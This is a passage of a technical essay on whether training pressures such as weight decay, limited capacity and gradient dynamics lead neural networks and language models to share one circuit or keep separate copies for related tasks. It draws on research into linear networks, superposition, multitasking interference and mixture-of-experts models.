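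The missing gates matter a great deal. Without them, the shared chain sends every answer to both outputs, so a plan for a maze also appears where a schedule should be. This is harmless if training scores only the output for the current task. If training scores both, a linear network saves nothing by sharing. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) gives the lowest possible cost of a linear network with L layers as

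L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values, the strengths of the network's independent channels. Keeping two tasks apart takes two channels of strength 1, which cost 2L at any depth. The shared chain is cheaper because it computes something else, a mixture of the two tasks.

A nonlinear network can do better than a linear one because it can use one channel for different tasks at different times. For networks with ReLU-like neurons, *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that as depth grows, the weight-decay penalty per layer settles between two measures of how many independent numbers the network must carry from input to output. The proof builds a network in which most layers only hold those numbers, and each number adds 1 to the penalty per layer. Suppose a planner's state takes ten numbers. Two separate planners would have to carry 20,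 while a shared one would carry the ten plus one more to mark which task is active. By this rough count, gating adds relatively little to the penalty when the planner's state is large. If the state were a single number, the marker would cancel the saving, as in the linear network.

### Several copies for one output

Two planners could also work on the same task and add up their answers. If k chains each supply 1/k of the signal, the weights in each chain multiply to 1/k, so each weight is k^(−1/L). The total cost is

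k × L × k^(−2/L) = L × k^(1−2/L).

The table compares this with the case of two tasks.

| Layers, L | Two tasks, separate chains | Two tasks, shared middle | One output, one chain | One output, two chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no middle layers | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.5 | 10 | 17.4 |

Weight decay penalises one shared circuit less than two copies only when the circuit has more than two layers. With one layer, two copies have the lower penalty, since two weights of ½ incur half the penalty of one weight of 1. With two layers, the penalties are equal. In a ten-layer chain, halving the signal each copy carries only lets each weight fall from 1 to 0.93, so using two copies nearly doubles the total penalty.

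*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) replaces each weight in a network with a product of D factors and applies ordinary weight decay to the factors. This penalizes each original weight in proportion to its size raised to the power 2/D, the same exponent as before, and drives many weights to zero. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove a related result for whole ReLU networks. In networks with more than two layers of weights, and at least two inputs and two outputs, a blend of two functions with equal representation costs can have a higher representation cost than either of them. This can't happen with two layers of weights. The tendency to concentrate work in deep networks therefore extends beyond the one-weight layers in the illustration.

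Even when weight decay favors one copy, training may not reach it. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* notes that linear networks with more than two layers can have local minima with more channels than the task needs. When weight decay has no preference, redundant neurons can remain. Shenouda and colleagues cut the last hidden layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, from 512 neurons to 99. Accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%, and the summed squared weights fell by only 0.2%. A hidden layer has one set of weights on each side, which corresponds to L = 2, so it makes sense that removing the other 413 neurons barely reduced the weight decay penalty.

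### A case where weight decay adds copies

In small transformers trained on modular addition, weight decay increased redundancy. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53, like adding hours on a 53-hour clock. A network can represent each number as an angle and add the angles. Increasing the number by one can turn the angle by 1/53 of a full turn, 2/53, or any other multiple of 1/53 up to 26/53. Each choice is called a mode, and any one mode is enough to solve the task.

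In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers on half of the 2,809 possible sums. Training used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual setting for language models. After about 800 passes over the data, the networks grokked, reaching perfect accuracy on the other half. Schiffman then looked for each network's core, a small set of directions in the space of activations. Keeping only the core preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to about chance. Over 20,000 passes, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50.

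To find out whether weight decay was responsible, Schiffman copied the networks after 900 passes and switched weight decay off in the copies. The copies' cores stayed compact. In the networks that kept weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to do the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed before the networks failed at it rose sharply. These networks also added modes until they were using nearly all 26. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, could also encourage backups, but it stayed on in both versions, so it can't account for the difference.

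Schiffman explains this with a minimum-norm argument. Let αₖ be the strength of mode k. To give the right answer, the network needs a margin of at least δ, where the margin is the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. Each unit of strength in mode k adds ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/53) to the margin. If the modes use nearly independent sets of weights, the summed squared weights are roughly the sum of the αₖ². Training then has to minimise

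α₁² + α₂² + … + α₂₆², subject to α₁ψ₁ + α₂ψ₂ + … + α₂₆ψ₂₆ ≥ δ.

The solution makes each αₖ proportional to ψₖ, so every mode is active. The best single mode adds almost 2 to the margin per unit of strength, so on its own it would need a strength of about δ/2, giving a penalty of about δ²/4. Using all 26 modes reduces the penalty to δ²/39.75, about a tenth as much.

This matches the one-layer row of the table, where the weight-decay penalty grows with the square of the signal. But the networks have several layers. If a mode's strength were the product of weights in two layers, its penalty would grow in proportion to αₖ, and the solution with the smallest penalty would use only the most efficient mode. With more layers, the penalty would favor a single mode even more strongly. Schiffman's argument therefore works only if something close to one layer of weights sets each mode's strength. The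 experiment shows that weight decay caused the growth, but it gives less support to this explanation of how.

The optimiser may offer another explanation. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW uses the full training set at every step and the weights converge, they converge to a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the loss with each weight's size capped at 1/λ. The sum of the squared weights plays no part. Under a cap, extra copies help at any depth. For example, two four-layer chains can produce a signal of 1 with weights of 0.84, while a single chain needs weights of 1. Schiffman's networks had a cap of 1, but they trained on batches of 512 examples, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Schiffman argues that once a network fits its training data, the loss gradients average out to roughly zero and weight decay is the only steady force left,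 as with an ordinary penalty. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Either way, the modes are copies that all contribute to the same task, whereas merging concerns copies that serve different tasks. The result is evidence against the idea that weight decay removes every redundant circuit, but it doesn't show whether a maze planner and a schedule planner would merge. They might instead become two planners that each contribute to both tasks. Schiffman trained networks on two to four copies of modular addition, each with its own symbols, to test a theory of how long grokking takes. The reported measurements (the delay and the number of frequencies in each copy's embedding) don't show whether the copies shared a circuit.

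### Weight decay in language models

In the chain illustration, much of the weight-decay penalty comes from the weights that carry a signal from one layer to the next. A transformer's running total carries the signal without needing weights. In *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, Boix-Adsera (2025) worked out how much of the preference for fewer channels remains in linear networks with this design. Some of it remains because the first and last layers, which convert the input and output, still need weights for every channel.

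With two-layer blocks like a transformer's MLPs, equal weight decay everywhere and unlimited depth, a channel of strength s has a weight-decay penalty of s if s is at most 1, and 1 + ln s if it is larger. Two channels of strength 1 therefore have a total penalty of 2, while the shared channel of strength 2 has a penalty of 1.69. Sharing reduces the penalty by 15%, compared with nearly 50% for very long chains without the running total. For signals ten times as strong, the reduction rises to 40%. These figures leave out gates too.

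They also cover only the penalty on weights that carry and amplify signals. A planner also needs neurons to do its computation, and a transformer with two planners has two sets of these neurons, both penalized. If the translators write mazes and schedules into the running total in the same format, one set of neurons can read both. The earlier comparison of planner and translator sizes then applies, with squared weights in place of a simple count. The balance theorem is exact only for neurons whose output scales with their input, such as ReLUs, and many language models use smoother activation functions.

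Attention heads provide a more direct test because they multiply pairs of weight matrices. One pair, the query and key matrices, determines which earlier tokens a head attends to. The other, the value and projection matrices, determines what it copies from them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that ordinary weight decay on the two matrices in a pair ends up acting as a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values. In a simple two-layer example with penalty strength λ, a channel with strength s in the data shrinks to s − λ, or disappears if s is less than λ. With λ = 0.4, a channel of strength 1 shrinks to 0.6 and a channel of strength 0.3 disappears.

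Weight decay removes weak channels but doesn't merge strong ones, since it penalizes two channels of strength 1 as much as one of strength 2. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay reduced the rank (the number of independent channels) of attention matrices in trained models, and that this could make language models worse. Han and colleagues later found a weaker effect in a model with a billion weights. With weight decay at the default setting of 0.1, the attention matrices stayed close to full rank. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely affected the value-projection product. So at the settings developers normally use, weight decay may not remove many channels, even where the theory most directly predicts that it will.

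AdamW was still the standard optimiser for training language models in November 2026, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). Its weight decay shrinks every weight at the same rate, so a planner used only for rare tasks decays as fast as one in constant use, but fewer training examples restore it. That could help remove a seldom-used copy, but only if another planner can already handle the same tasks. Otherwise the network would get worse at them.

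Xie and Li's cap does not favor merging planners. In the chain illustration, two separate chains can work with no weight above 1, and a shared chain also needs at least one weight that large. At a weight decay of 0.1, the cap would be 10, far above the typical size of a language model's weights, so the final state in their theorem is probably a poor guide to such models.

Changing the amount of weight decay usually has a small effect on how well a language model predicts text. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 130 million weights had a loss on new text of 3.112 without weight decay and 3.096 with the best setting, 0.2, an improvement of about 0.5%. Stronger decay seems to help most in short training runs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), most runs did better with 0.5 than with 0.1, except at the longest training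 length, 16.8 billion tokens. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the best settings for loss were between 0.5 and 1.0 with 20 training tokens per weight, but that 0.1 beat both 0.3 and 1.0 with 140 tokens per weight.

These results suggest that developers have little reason, particularly in long runs, to use the strong decay that drove the changes in Schiffman's networks, but they don't show how many planners a model has. One reason to use stronger decay is that Han and colleagues found it produced models that learned new tasks better afterwards. Simple classifiers could also identify a text's topic and sentiment more easily from those models' activations. Better-organised features might make it easier for several tasks to use the same circuit, though Han and colleagues didn't test this.

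The neuron-sharing result probably carries over best to language models, because it requires only two neurons that read the same running total in nearly the same way. Weight decay of 0.1 could plausibly merge some of these pairs. It is much less likely to merge two planners with different weights, because that would require new translators and changes to many neurons at once, and the weight penalty in the illustrations falls only once the shared planner works.

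Large language models also show some of the redundancy that Schiffman found in small ones. Schiffman tested six models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion weights, on identifying who receives a gift in a sentence. Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough to preserve the behaviour, but between 16 and 143 had to be removed to make it fail. Schiffman suggests that the cores may have grown as they did in modular addition. Without versions of the same models trained with less weight decay, we cannot tell whether weight decay added the spare dimensions or failed to remove them.

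## When does limited capacity force sharing, and when does interference prevent it?

A network too small to hold two planners must run both tasks on the same weights or do at least one of them badly, whatever the weight decay. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, built a simulated agent in this position.

Candadai and Izquierdo used simulated evolution to train agents to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines, to keep a pole balanced, or to do both. Each agent slides left and right and sees through seven rays. Its sensors feed a layer of interconnected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. Each generation, the best 4% of 100 candidates were kept and the rest were replaced with randomly altered copies. Agents needed at least two interneurons to succeed at either task. The best two-interneuron specialists scored 98.5% on catching and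 98.4% on balancing, while the best two-interneuron agent evolved for both tasks scored 95.8% and 95.4%.

Both tasks therefore ran on the same circuit, which lowered the score on each by about three points. The agent received no signal telling it which task it faced. Balancing specialists were no better than random agents at catching, and catching specialists were only slightly better than random at balancing, so learning one task gave little or no ability at the other. During part of each task the interneurons' activity was almost identical, although the agent was following a circle with one ray and a pole with others. At other times the activity differed, so the tasks shared all their weights but only some of their computation. An agent this small never had two circuits to merge, so the tasks shared one from the start.

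### How much a network can store

Language models are far larger, but their capacity is finite too. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode those sequences with the trained model than without it. This saving grew with the number of sequences until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits, so a model with a million weights could hold about 5,100 sequences.

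Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average information stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight in much smaller transformers, so the figure isn't the same for all transformers. Both figures measure what training achieved, and a better training method might store more.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity and only then began to improve on new text. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples. Large language models are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion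 weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that.

This supports the compression argument for examples but not for planners, since two separate general planners also avoid memorising. The remaining argument for merging planners is that they compete for weights. If merging them freed 600,000 weights, as in the earlier count, it would make room for about 2.2 million bits. That is less than 0.01% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights, and it lowers the loss only once the network has learned something useful to store there. A large language model would therefore lose very little by not sharing, whereas the two-interneuron agent would have failed at a task. Larger language models also share more features between languages than smaller ones do, so a shortage of room can't be the only cause of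 sharing.

### How many circuits fit in one network

Superposition makes it harder to tell when a network has run out of capacity, because circuits can overlap on the same neurons. If this overlap barely hurt performance, a network could keep hundreds of specialised planners without any pressure to merge them.

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) showed how to pack T small networks with n weights each into one large network when only k of them are active at a time. Each neuron of a small network is spread over several neurons of the large one, and each neuron of the large network is used by many small networks. Averaging over the large network's neurons then cancels most of the errors caused by overlap. The large network needs about kTn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs at least about Tn, because its weights have to contain enough bits to specify every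 small network. Overlapping circuits therefore saves neurons but not weights.

Part of the original mathematics was wrong, because the errors grew too quickly from one layer to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired it with a different arrangement. Suppose the large network has D neurons in each layer, each circuit needs d, and at most z circuits are active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of circuits that fit is

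T ≈ D² / (z²d²).

With D = 10,000 and d = 100, only 100 circuits fit without overlap. The formula gives 10,000 if one circuit runs at a time, but if ten run at once it gives 100, the same as without overlap. The number of features a network can store without computing anything from them grows exponentially with D. An estimate based on stored features would therefore greatly overstate how many separate planners a network could hold.

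The limit comes from noise. An active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer some of it leaks back. Switching a circuit off removes its activations but leaves its weights in place, so the noise depends on every circuit in the network. In an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer onwards, its typical size is proportional to

√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

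This is bad for planners, which probably need many layers. At the same level of noise, a network could hold only a tenth as many 41-layer circuits as 5-layer ones.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the arrangement with handwritten weights. Each circuit had six layers and rotated a two-dimensional arrow by a fixed angle at every layer if an "on" signal was present. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, 250 circuits could fit without overlap, and the formula suggests up to 62,500 with overlap. In practice, it was already hard to fit about 500. The main failure was that noise switched on circuits that should have been off, and these then produced more noise.

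In a comment below the post, a co-author says that the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At a width of 1,000, that allows 250 circuits, the same number as without overlap. If the same limit holds at a width of 10,000, it allows 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without overlap, so overlap may become much more useful in wide networks.

A large model therefore has plenty of room for both a maze planner and a schedule planner, and the two are well suited to superposition because they seldom need to run at the same time. But the second planner still takes up about as much capacity as it would on its own neurons, so limited capacity creates a small, steady pressure to remove it without forcing its removal.

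*Rotations in Superposition* suggests that real models may instead share circuits between facts. A model that knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France doesn't need two separate lookup circuits, because every lookup that ends in "Paris" could use the same neurons. If so, many apparent abilities may come from a much smaller set of fairly general circuits. Bushnaq reports very early results from GPT-2 Small that fit this idea, since the model rarely seems to have more simple circuit pieces than it has neurons in a layer. The post labels all of this as speculation.

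The formulas also assume that different circuits have unrelated weights, which isn't true of duplicates. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention in a footnote that circuits doing similar things can reuse some of the same parts, but that their errors may then add up instead of cancelling. Two nearly identical planners could therefore interfere with each other if they overlapped, and the network would do better to merge them fully or keep them on different neurons.

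### Two problems at once

Sharing a circuit can cause more serious interference than noise from overlap. A planner used for both mazes and schedules can hold only one partial plan at a time in a given set of units, so it can't use those units to work on both problems at once.

Psychologists have studied this kind of interference to explain why people can walk and talk at the same time but can't do mental arithmetic while planning a shopping list. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) describes a network that sees coloured words and can either name the colour aloud or read the word aloud. It then has to learn to respond to the word with a hand movement. It learns this faster by reusing its existing word units. But if it then has to name the colour and make the hand movement at the same time, the word units also activate reading aloud,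 and the spoken word competes with the colour name. Separate word units for the hand movement would prevent this but take longer to learn. Colour naming and the hand movement interfere even though they have different inputs and outputs, because reading aloud uses the same word units as the hand movement and the same spoken output as colour naming.

In *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) tested how far such conflicts limit a network. They trained 400 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each and made the tasks share as much as possible. For each network, they drew a graph with a point for every task and a link between any two that conflict. The size of the largest group of tasks with no links between them predicted how many tasks the network could do at once, and accuracy dropped when it had to do more.

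That maximum grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it applies to a carefully chosen group of tasks. For tasks chosen at random, their approximation amounts to this: if any two tasks conflict with probability p, then γ tasks can all run together with probability

(1 − p)^(γ(γ−1)/2).

With p = 0.2, the probability is 80% for two tasks, 11% for five and less than 0.01% for ten. The formula doesn't include the network's size, so a larger network with the same density of conflicts has the same probability. Adding layers lowers the probability, because the tasks' paths can cross at each one. Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* that every architecture has some trade-off of this kind between connectivity and multitasking.

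The cost may still be worth paying. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, modelled an agent that earns one point for each task it gets right. Shared representations are faster to learn, but they force the agent to do its tasks one after another, which costs C points for the second task, 2C for the third, and so on. Suppose half of the trials ask for one task and half ask for two. Let r be the number of successes that separate representations would bring over the whole period, as a fraction of the number that shared ones would bring. Sharing is then the better choice if

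C < 3(1 − r).

If slower learning reduces successes by 10%, so that r = 0.9, sharing is better as long as the penalty for waiting is less than 0.3 points. Over a wide range of settings, the agent chose to share, which sped up learning but somewhat reduced long-run performance.

Musslick and Cohen add that long practice at doing two tasks at once can separate representations that began as shared. If the same applies to planners, training could split one planner into two.

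Transformers avoid most interference between tasks that use the same planner at once, because they apply the same weights at every position but keep separate activations for each. One planner can therefore work on a maze at one token and on a schedule at another. Two problems interfere only if a single position needs both plans in the same layers, and training penalises this only if the data include such cases. Interference during use therefore gives a language model less reason than a brain to keep two planners.

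### When tasks pull on the same weights

Tasks can also interfere while a network is learning, even if they never run together. Suppose a batch of training data contains both mazes and schedules. Gradient descent adds the slopes of the two losses, g_M for mazes and g_S for schedules, and moves the shared weights against the sum. With learning rate η, a small step changes the maze loss by about

−η(|g_M|² + g_M · g_S).

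If the slopes point in similar directions, g_M · g_S is positive and each task speeds up learning on the other. The step makes the network worse at mazes if the slopes oppose each other enough that g_M · g_S is negative and larger in magnitude than |g_M|².

The effect is stronger when the tasks come one after the other, because there are no more maze examples to correct the changes to the weights. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people and neural networks one rule-based task, then a second, and then retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both benefited more from what they already knew but did worse on the retest. The networks reused representations from the first task to learn the second, which sped up learning but overwrote the earlier knowledge.

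Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", transferred more to the second task but suffered more interference. Others, called "splitters", avoided interference but transferred less. Networks showed the same two profiles. Those that substantially changed their internal features during learning behaved like lumpers, while those that mostly kept their initial features and adjusted how they read them out behaved like splitters. Whether a network shares therefore depends partly on how it is trained, as well as on its tasks.

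*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that a network learned two tasks faster when they had identical dimensions and similar structures, and in effect treated them as one task. When the dimensions were similar but not identical, using overlapping representations caused interference. This counts against merging, since the most likely candidates for it are two planners that are almost interchangeable.

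Language models usually train on a mixture of tasks, so learning one task is less likely to overwrite another. Instead, interference tends to produce a compromise that suits neither task perfectly.

### How different must two tasks be to justify a second copy?

A small example puts a number on that compromise. Suppose a maze planner works best when a certain weight is 1, and a schedule planner works best when the same weight is 1 − d. The loss for each task is the squared distance from its preferred value, and weight decay adds 0.01 times the square of every weight. A single shared weight w then has a total cost of

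(w − 1)² + (w − 1 + d)² + 0.01w².

The best value is close to the midpoint, 1 − d/2. Each task then misses its target by about d/2, so the two losses add up to about d²/2. A second copy of the weight would remove nearly all of this loss and add roughly 0.01 to the penalty, so it pays for itself when d²/2 is greater than about 0.01, or d is greater than about 0.14. Solving the problem exactly for a penalty of c times each squared weight gives a break-even point where

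d² + 2cd − 2c = 0.

For c = 0.01, the threshold is d ≈ 0.13, so a 13% difference between the tasks' preferred values is enough to justify a second copy. The threshold is roughly √(2c), so weight decay a hundred times weaker would lower it only by a factor of ten, to about 0.014.

Two planners that developed separately would usually differ by much more than 13% at most of their weights, even if they ran the same algorithm, because equivalent neurons can appear in any order and at different scales. Averaging their weights would ruin both. They could share weights without much compromise only if training first matched the order and scale of their neurons.

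The threshold also depends on how common each task is. If schedules make up a fraction p of the examples, the average loss from compromise is about p(1 − p)d². With equal numbers of mazes and schedules, that is 0.25d². If only 1% of the examples are schedules, it is 0.0099d², about 25 times less. The shared weight is then almost exactly the best value for mazes, and nearly all the remaining loss is on schedules. So a rare task is more likely to end up using a common task's circuit, even when that circuit fits it poorly.

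So far we have considered only two options, sharing a weight and copying it. The network could also keep a shared weight and add a small correction that is active only on schedules. The table compares the lowest total loss for each option.

| Difference between tasks, d | One shared weight | Two separate weights | Shared weight plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0140 | 0.0179 | 0.0100 |
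| 0.2 | 0.0281 | 0.0162 | 0.0103 |
| 0.8 | 0.3236 | 0.0103 | 0.0160 |

When the tasks differ only slightly, the correction adds less to the training loss than either alternative. A correction of 0.1 has a hundredth of the weight-decay penalty of a full copy. Separate weights are best only when the tasks differ so much that the correction would be larger than a full copy.

These figures don't count the extra neurons a real network needs to switch the second weight or the correction on for schedules and off for mazes. If this switch takes many neurons, a single compromise weight may remain the best option even at larger differences. But many of a planner's weights could use the same switch, so it might add few neurons per weight. The example therefore makes partial merging look more likely than either one fully shared planner or two separate ones. A common core could handle most of the planning,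 with smaller parts adapted to each task.

### Experts that relearn the same material

Some language-model developers have deliberately built this arrangement into their networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the MLP in a transformer block. A router sends each token to a few experts, so the model can have a very large number of weights but use only a fraction of them for any one token.

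The drawback is that tokens sent to different experts may need some of the same knowledge. *DeepSeekMoE (2024)* argues that several experts may then learn it separately. If each of 16 experts spent a fifth of its weights on the same material, the 15 unnecessary copies would use as many weights as three experts.

Gradient descent has no easy way to remove these copies. The layer runs the experts chosen for a token in parallel and adds their outputs, so an expert can't use the contents of another that the router didn't choose. If an expert lost its copy of the common material, the network would do worse on the tokens routed to that expert, even though the same material was available elsewhere in the layer. The copies are wasteful for the network as a whole, but they persist because routing keeps them apart.

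DeepSeekMoE addresses this by keeping some experts always active. It first splits the experts into smaller ones, so a layer that used 2 of its 16 experts might now use 8 of 64. It then sets aside a few, say two, as shared experts that process every token. The router chooses six of the other 62, so the total computation stays the same. The shared experts can hold the common material, which leaves the others free to specialise. This resembles the shared weight with a correction, because every token gets the same common computation plus a contribution from the experts chosen for it.

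According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, DeepSeek uses this layer in place of the ordinary MLP. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise describes shared experts as a way to reduce redundancy and use weights more efficiently. Shared experts may also learn faster. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that estimating a shared expert to a given accuracy takes less data than estimating a routed one. In the example above, each shared expert processes every token, while the average routed expert processes about a tenth of them.

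The evidence that ordinary experts duplicate one another is less direct. *ResMoE* (2025) notes that Mixtral, which has no shared experts, sends roughly equal numbers of tokens to each expert, which suggests that each holds some general knowledge. But developers often train routers to spread the load evenly, so equal use would be likely anyway. Stronger evidence comes from attempts to shrink trained models by merging their experts, which worked poorly on DeepSeekMoE. *ResMoE* attributes this to the shared expert having made the others more distinct. DeepSeekMoE's experts also have only 8.7 million weights each, against 176.2 million for Mixtral's, so the finer division may explain some of the difference.

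## Would gradient descent reach the shared circuit?

Gradient descent can reach a shared planner only if a downhill path leads there from the network's current weights, so a shared planner might never form even if it is the best solution available. The network might learn one planner for both mazes and schedules from the start, or it might learn two and merge them later. The case for early sharing is much stronger than for late merging.

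### A race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives the main theoretical argument for early sharing. A weight that serves many tasks receives gradient from all of them, so it learns faster than a weight that serves only one.

Their network has M types of input and M types of output, and every combination of the two is a task. For example, mazes and schedules could be the input types, and the best first step and the total cost of the plan could be the output types, which makes four tasks. Each input type has its own first layer and each output type has its own last layer. Gates switch on only the two layers that the current task needs. The hidden part in between can send all M² tasks through the same weights or divide them among separate routes. Let P be the number of tasks on each route, so P = 1 means no sharing and P = M² means full sharing.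 The strengths of the layers then grow as

τ db₁/dt = (√P / M²) b₁b₂E

τ db₂/dt = (P / M²) b₁²E

where b₁ is the strength of the input and output layers, b₂ is the strength of the hidden layer and τ sets the time scale. E is the remaining error, s − b₁²b₂d, where s measures how strongly the inputs predict the right outputs and d measures how much the inputs vary.

With M = 10, going from no sharing (P = 1) to full sharing (P = 100) multiplies the hidden layer's learning rate by 100 and the outer layers' rate by 10. If the shared and unshared routes start from the same very small weights, the shared route learns about 24 times as fast overall, according to the equations.

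A network that contains both kinds of route adds their outputs together, so the same remaining error trains all of them. The shared route grows first and removes most of that error. Little is then left to train the dedicated routes, so they stay weak.

Saxe and colleagues checked whether shared or dedicated routes had come to dominate by training the network on only some of the combinations and testing it on the rest. A dedicated route for an untrained combination would have learned nothing, so correct answers on those combinations are a sign of sharing. With M = 10, shared routes reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations. They found a similar threshold on image classification tasks made by rotating the images and permuting the labels, with up to 10,000 combinations.

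The threshold matters for planners. If a network only ever maps mazes to moves and schedules to job orders, it has two tasks, and neither kind of input is ever paired with the other's kind of output. By the same counting, sharing would double the hidden layer's learning rate but wouldn't speed up the translators. The advantage is larger for a network that has to answer many kinds of questions about many kinds of planning problems, which is arguably closer to what a language model does.

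The race also depends on small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues started from large ones, the networks still learned every trained task, but by slightly adjusting their initial random features. Each input type kept its own random representation, and the networks failed on untrained combinations.

The theory has two more limits. Its network is linear apart from the gates, which the researchers set by hand, so training does not have to learn that two kinds of problem belong on the same route. All the tasks also need exactly the same computation in the middle, whereas the best maze planner and the best schedule planner probably differ a little.

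### When the network learns its own gates

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ReLU networks, whose neurons act as their own gates by switching off on some inputs. The paper's network receives an object and one of three contexts, and has to list the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one.

Jarvis and colleagues found a gated linear network that reproduced the ReLU network's training almost exactly, and used its gates to see which neurons were active in each context. One group of neurons was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two. No neuron was active in only one context. Each group produced some wrong outputs, which the other groups learned to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues also showed that this arrangement learned fastest of those that a ReLU network with one hidden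 layer could implement on this task. They ruled out most alternatives with a proof and the remaining two with simulations. With four or five contexts, each group that wasn't active in every context was active in all but one, so reuse increased as contexts were added.

Sharing can therefore emerge without hand-set gates, but it doesn't have to be one planner with a translator for each task. If planning tasks followed this pattern, removing any one group of neurons would damage several tasks, but no single group would be the planner. They didn't test the pattern with only two contexts. If it held there, one group would serve both tasks and each task would also have its own group, much like the shared weight with a correction in the previous section. Looking up properties is also much simpler than search.

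A smaller experiment in the same work shows that the fastest solution to learn isn't always the simplest. The network had to separate two classes of points that a flat boundary could divide with a gap of 2Δ. When Δ fell below about 0.82, the network learned a more complicated boundary because it was quicker to learn, even though a flat one would still have worked. Similarly, training could produce two specialized planners instead of one compact shared planner if the shared one took longer to learn.

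A network may not align its representations of two tasks even when the tasks are the same. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition on a 113-hour clock in two "languages" that had no symbols in common. Questions in each language had answers only in that language, so the setup resembles a maze planner and a schedule planner that run the same algorithm. Across 20 trained models, the answers in the two languages were stored in closely overlapping sets of directions, but the two languages' directions for the same number had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

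The proposed explanation is that addition doesn't determine which numbers in the two languages correspond. If a + b = c on the clock, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so the network could match every number in one language with its double in the other and all the sums would still be right. There are 12,656 such relabellings. When the models also had to report the larger of two numbers, only the correct matching was possible, and the similarity rose to 0.843.

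Pathway counting is therefore only part of the explanation, because the tasks also need enough structure to fix a common format. Planning problems have a start, a goal and costs to minimize, so they probably leave fewer possible matchings than addition does. However, the overlapping directions don't show that one set of weights did the arithmetic for both languages, because two separate circuits could also write their answers in those directions.

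### Why two working planners tend to stay separate

Suppose the network has already learned two accurate planners. The gradient of the loss with respect to any weight is the remaining error multiplied by that weight's effect on the output. Because both planners are accurate, the error is close to zero, and so is any gradient towards merging them.

A small example makes this concrete. Let a be the strength of the maze planner's contribution to the maze answer. There could also be a detour through the schedule planner, whose strength is uv, where u is the translator into that planner and v is the translator out of it. If the correct answer has strength 1, the loss on mazes is

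(1 − a − uv)².

With a = 1 and u = v = 0, every slope of the loss is zero. Lowering a and raising uv by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward that change. A language model's loss never quite reaches zero, because a little more confidence in the right answer always lowers it. But the easiest way to gain that confidence is to strengthen the planner the network already uses.

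The planners might instead merge by drifting towards the same weights, but this can make both worse on the way, even if they run the same algorithm. Suppose each planner is a chain of two weights that must multiply to 1. The maze planner has weights (1, 1) and the schedule planner has (−1, −1), which works equally well. If they move towards each other at the same speed, they reach (½, ½) and (−½, −½), where each produces a quarter of the correct output, and then meet at (0, 0), where both produce zero. Every path from one solution to the other passes through a point with zero output, because the first weight has to change sign.

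Weight decay pushes both planners towards zero, but only slightly. If the loss is the squared error and the penalty is 0.01 times each squared weight, each planner moves about 0.5% of the way to the meeting point and stops. Moving further would increase the squared error by more than it reduced the penalty.

Large networks can get around such barriers, for example by copying the schedule planner into spare neurons, connecting the copy to mazes, and fading out the old maze planner as the copy takes over. The loss need not rise at any point. But this path is long and nearly flat, so something other than the task loss would have to push the network along it.

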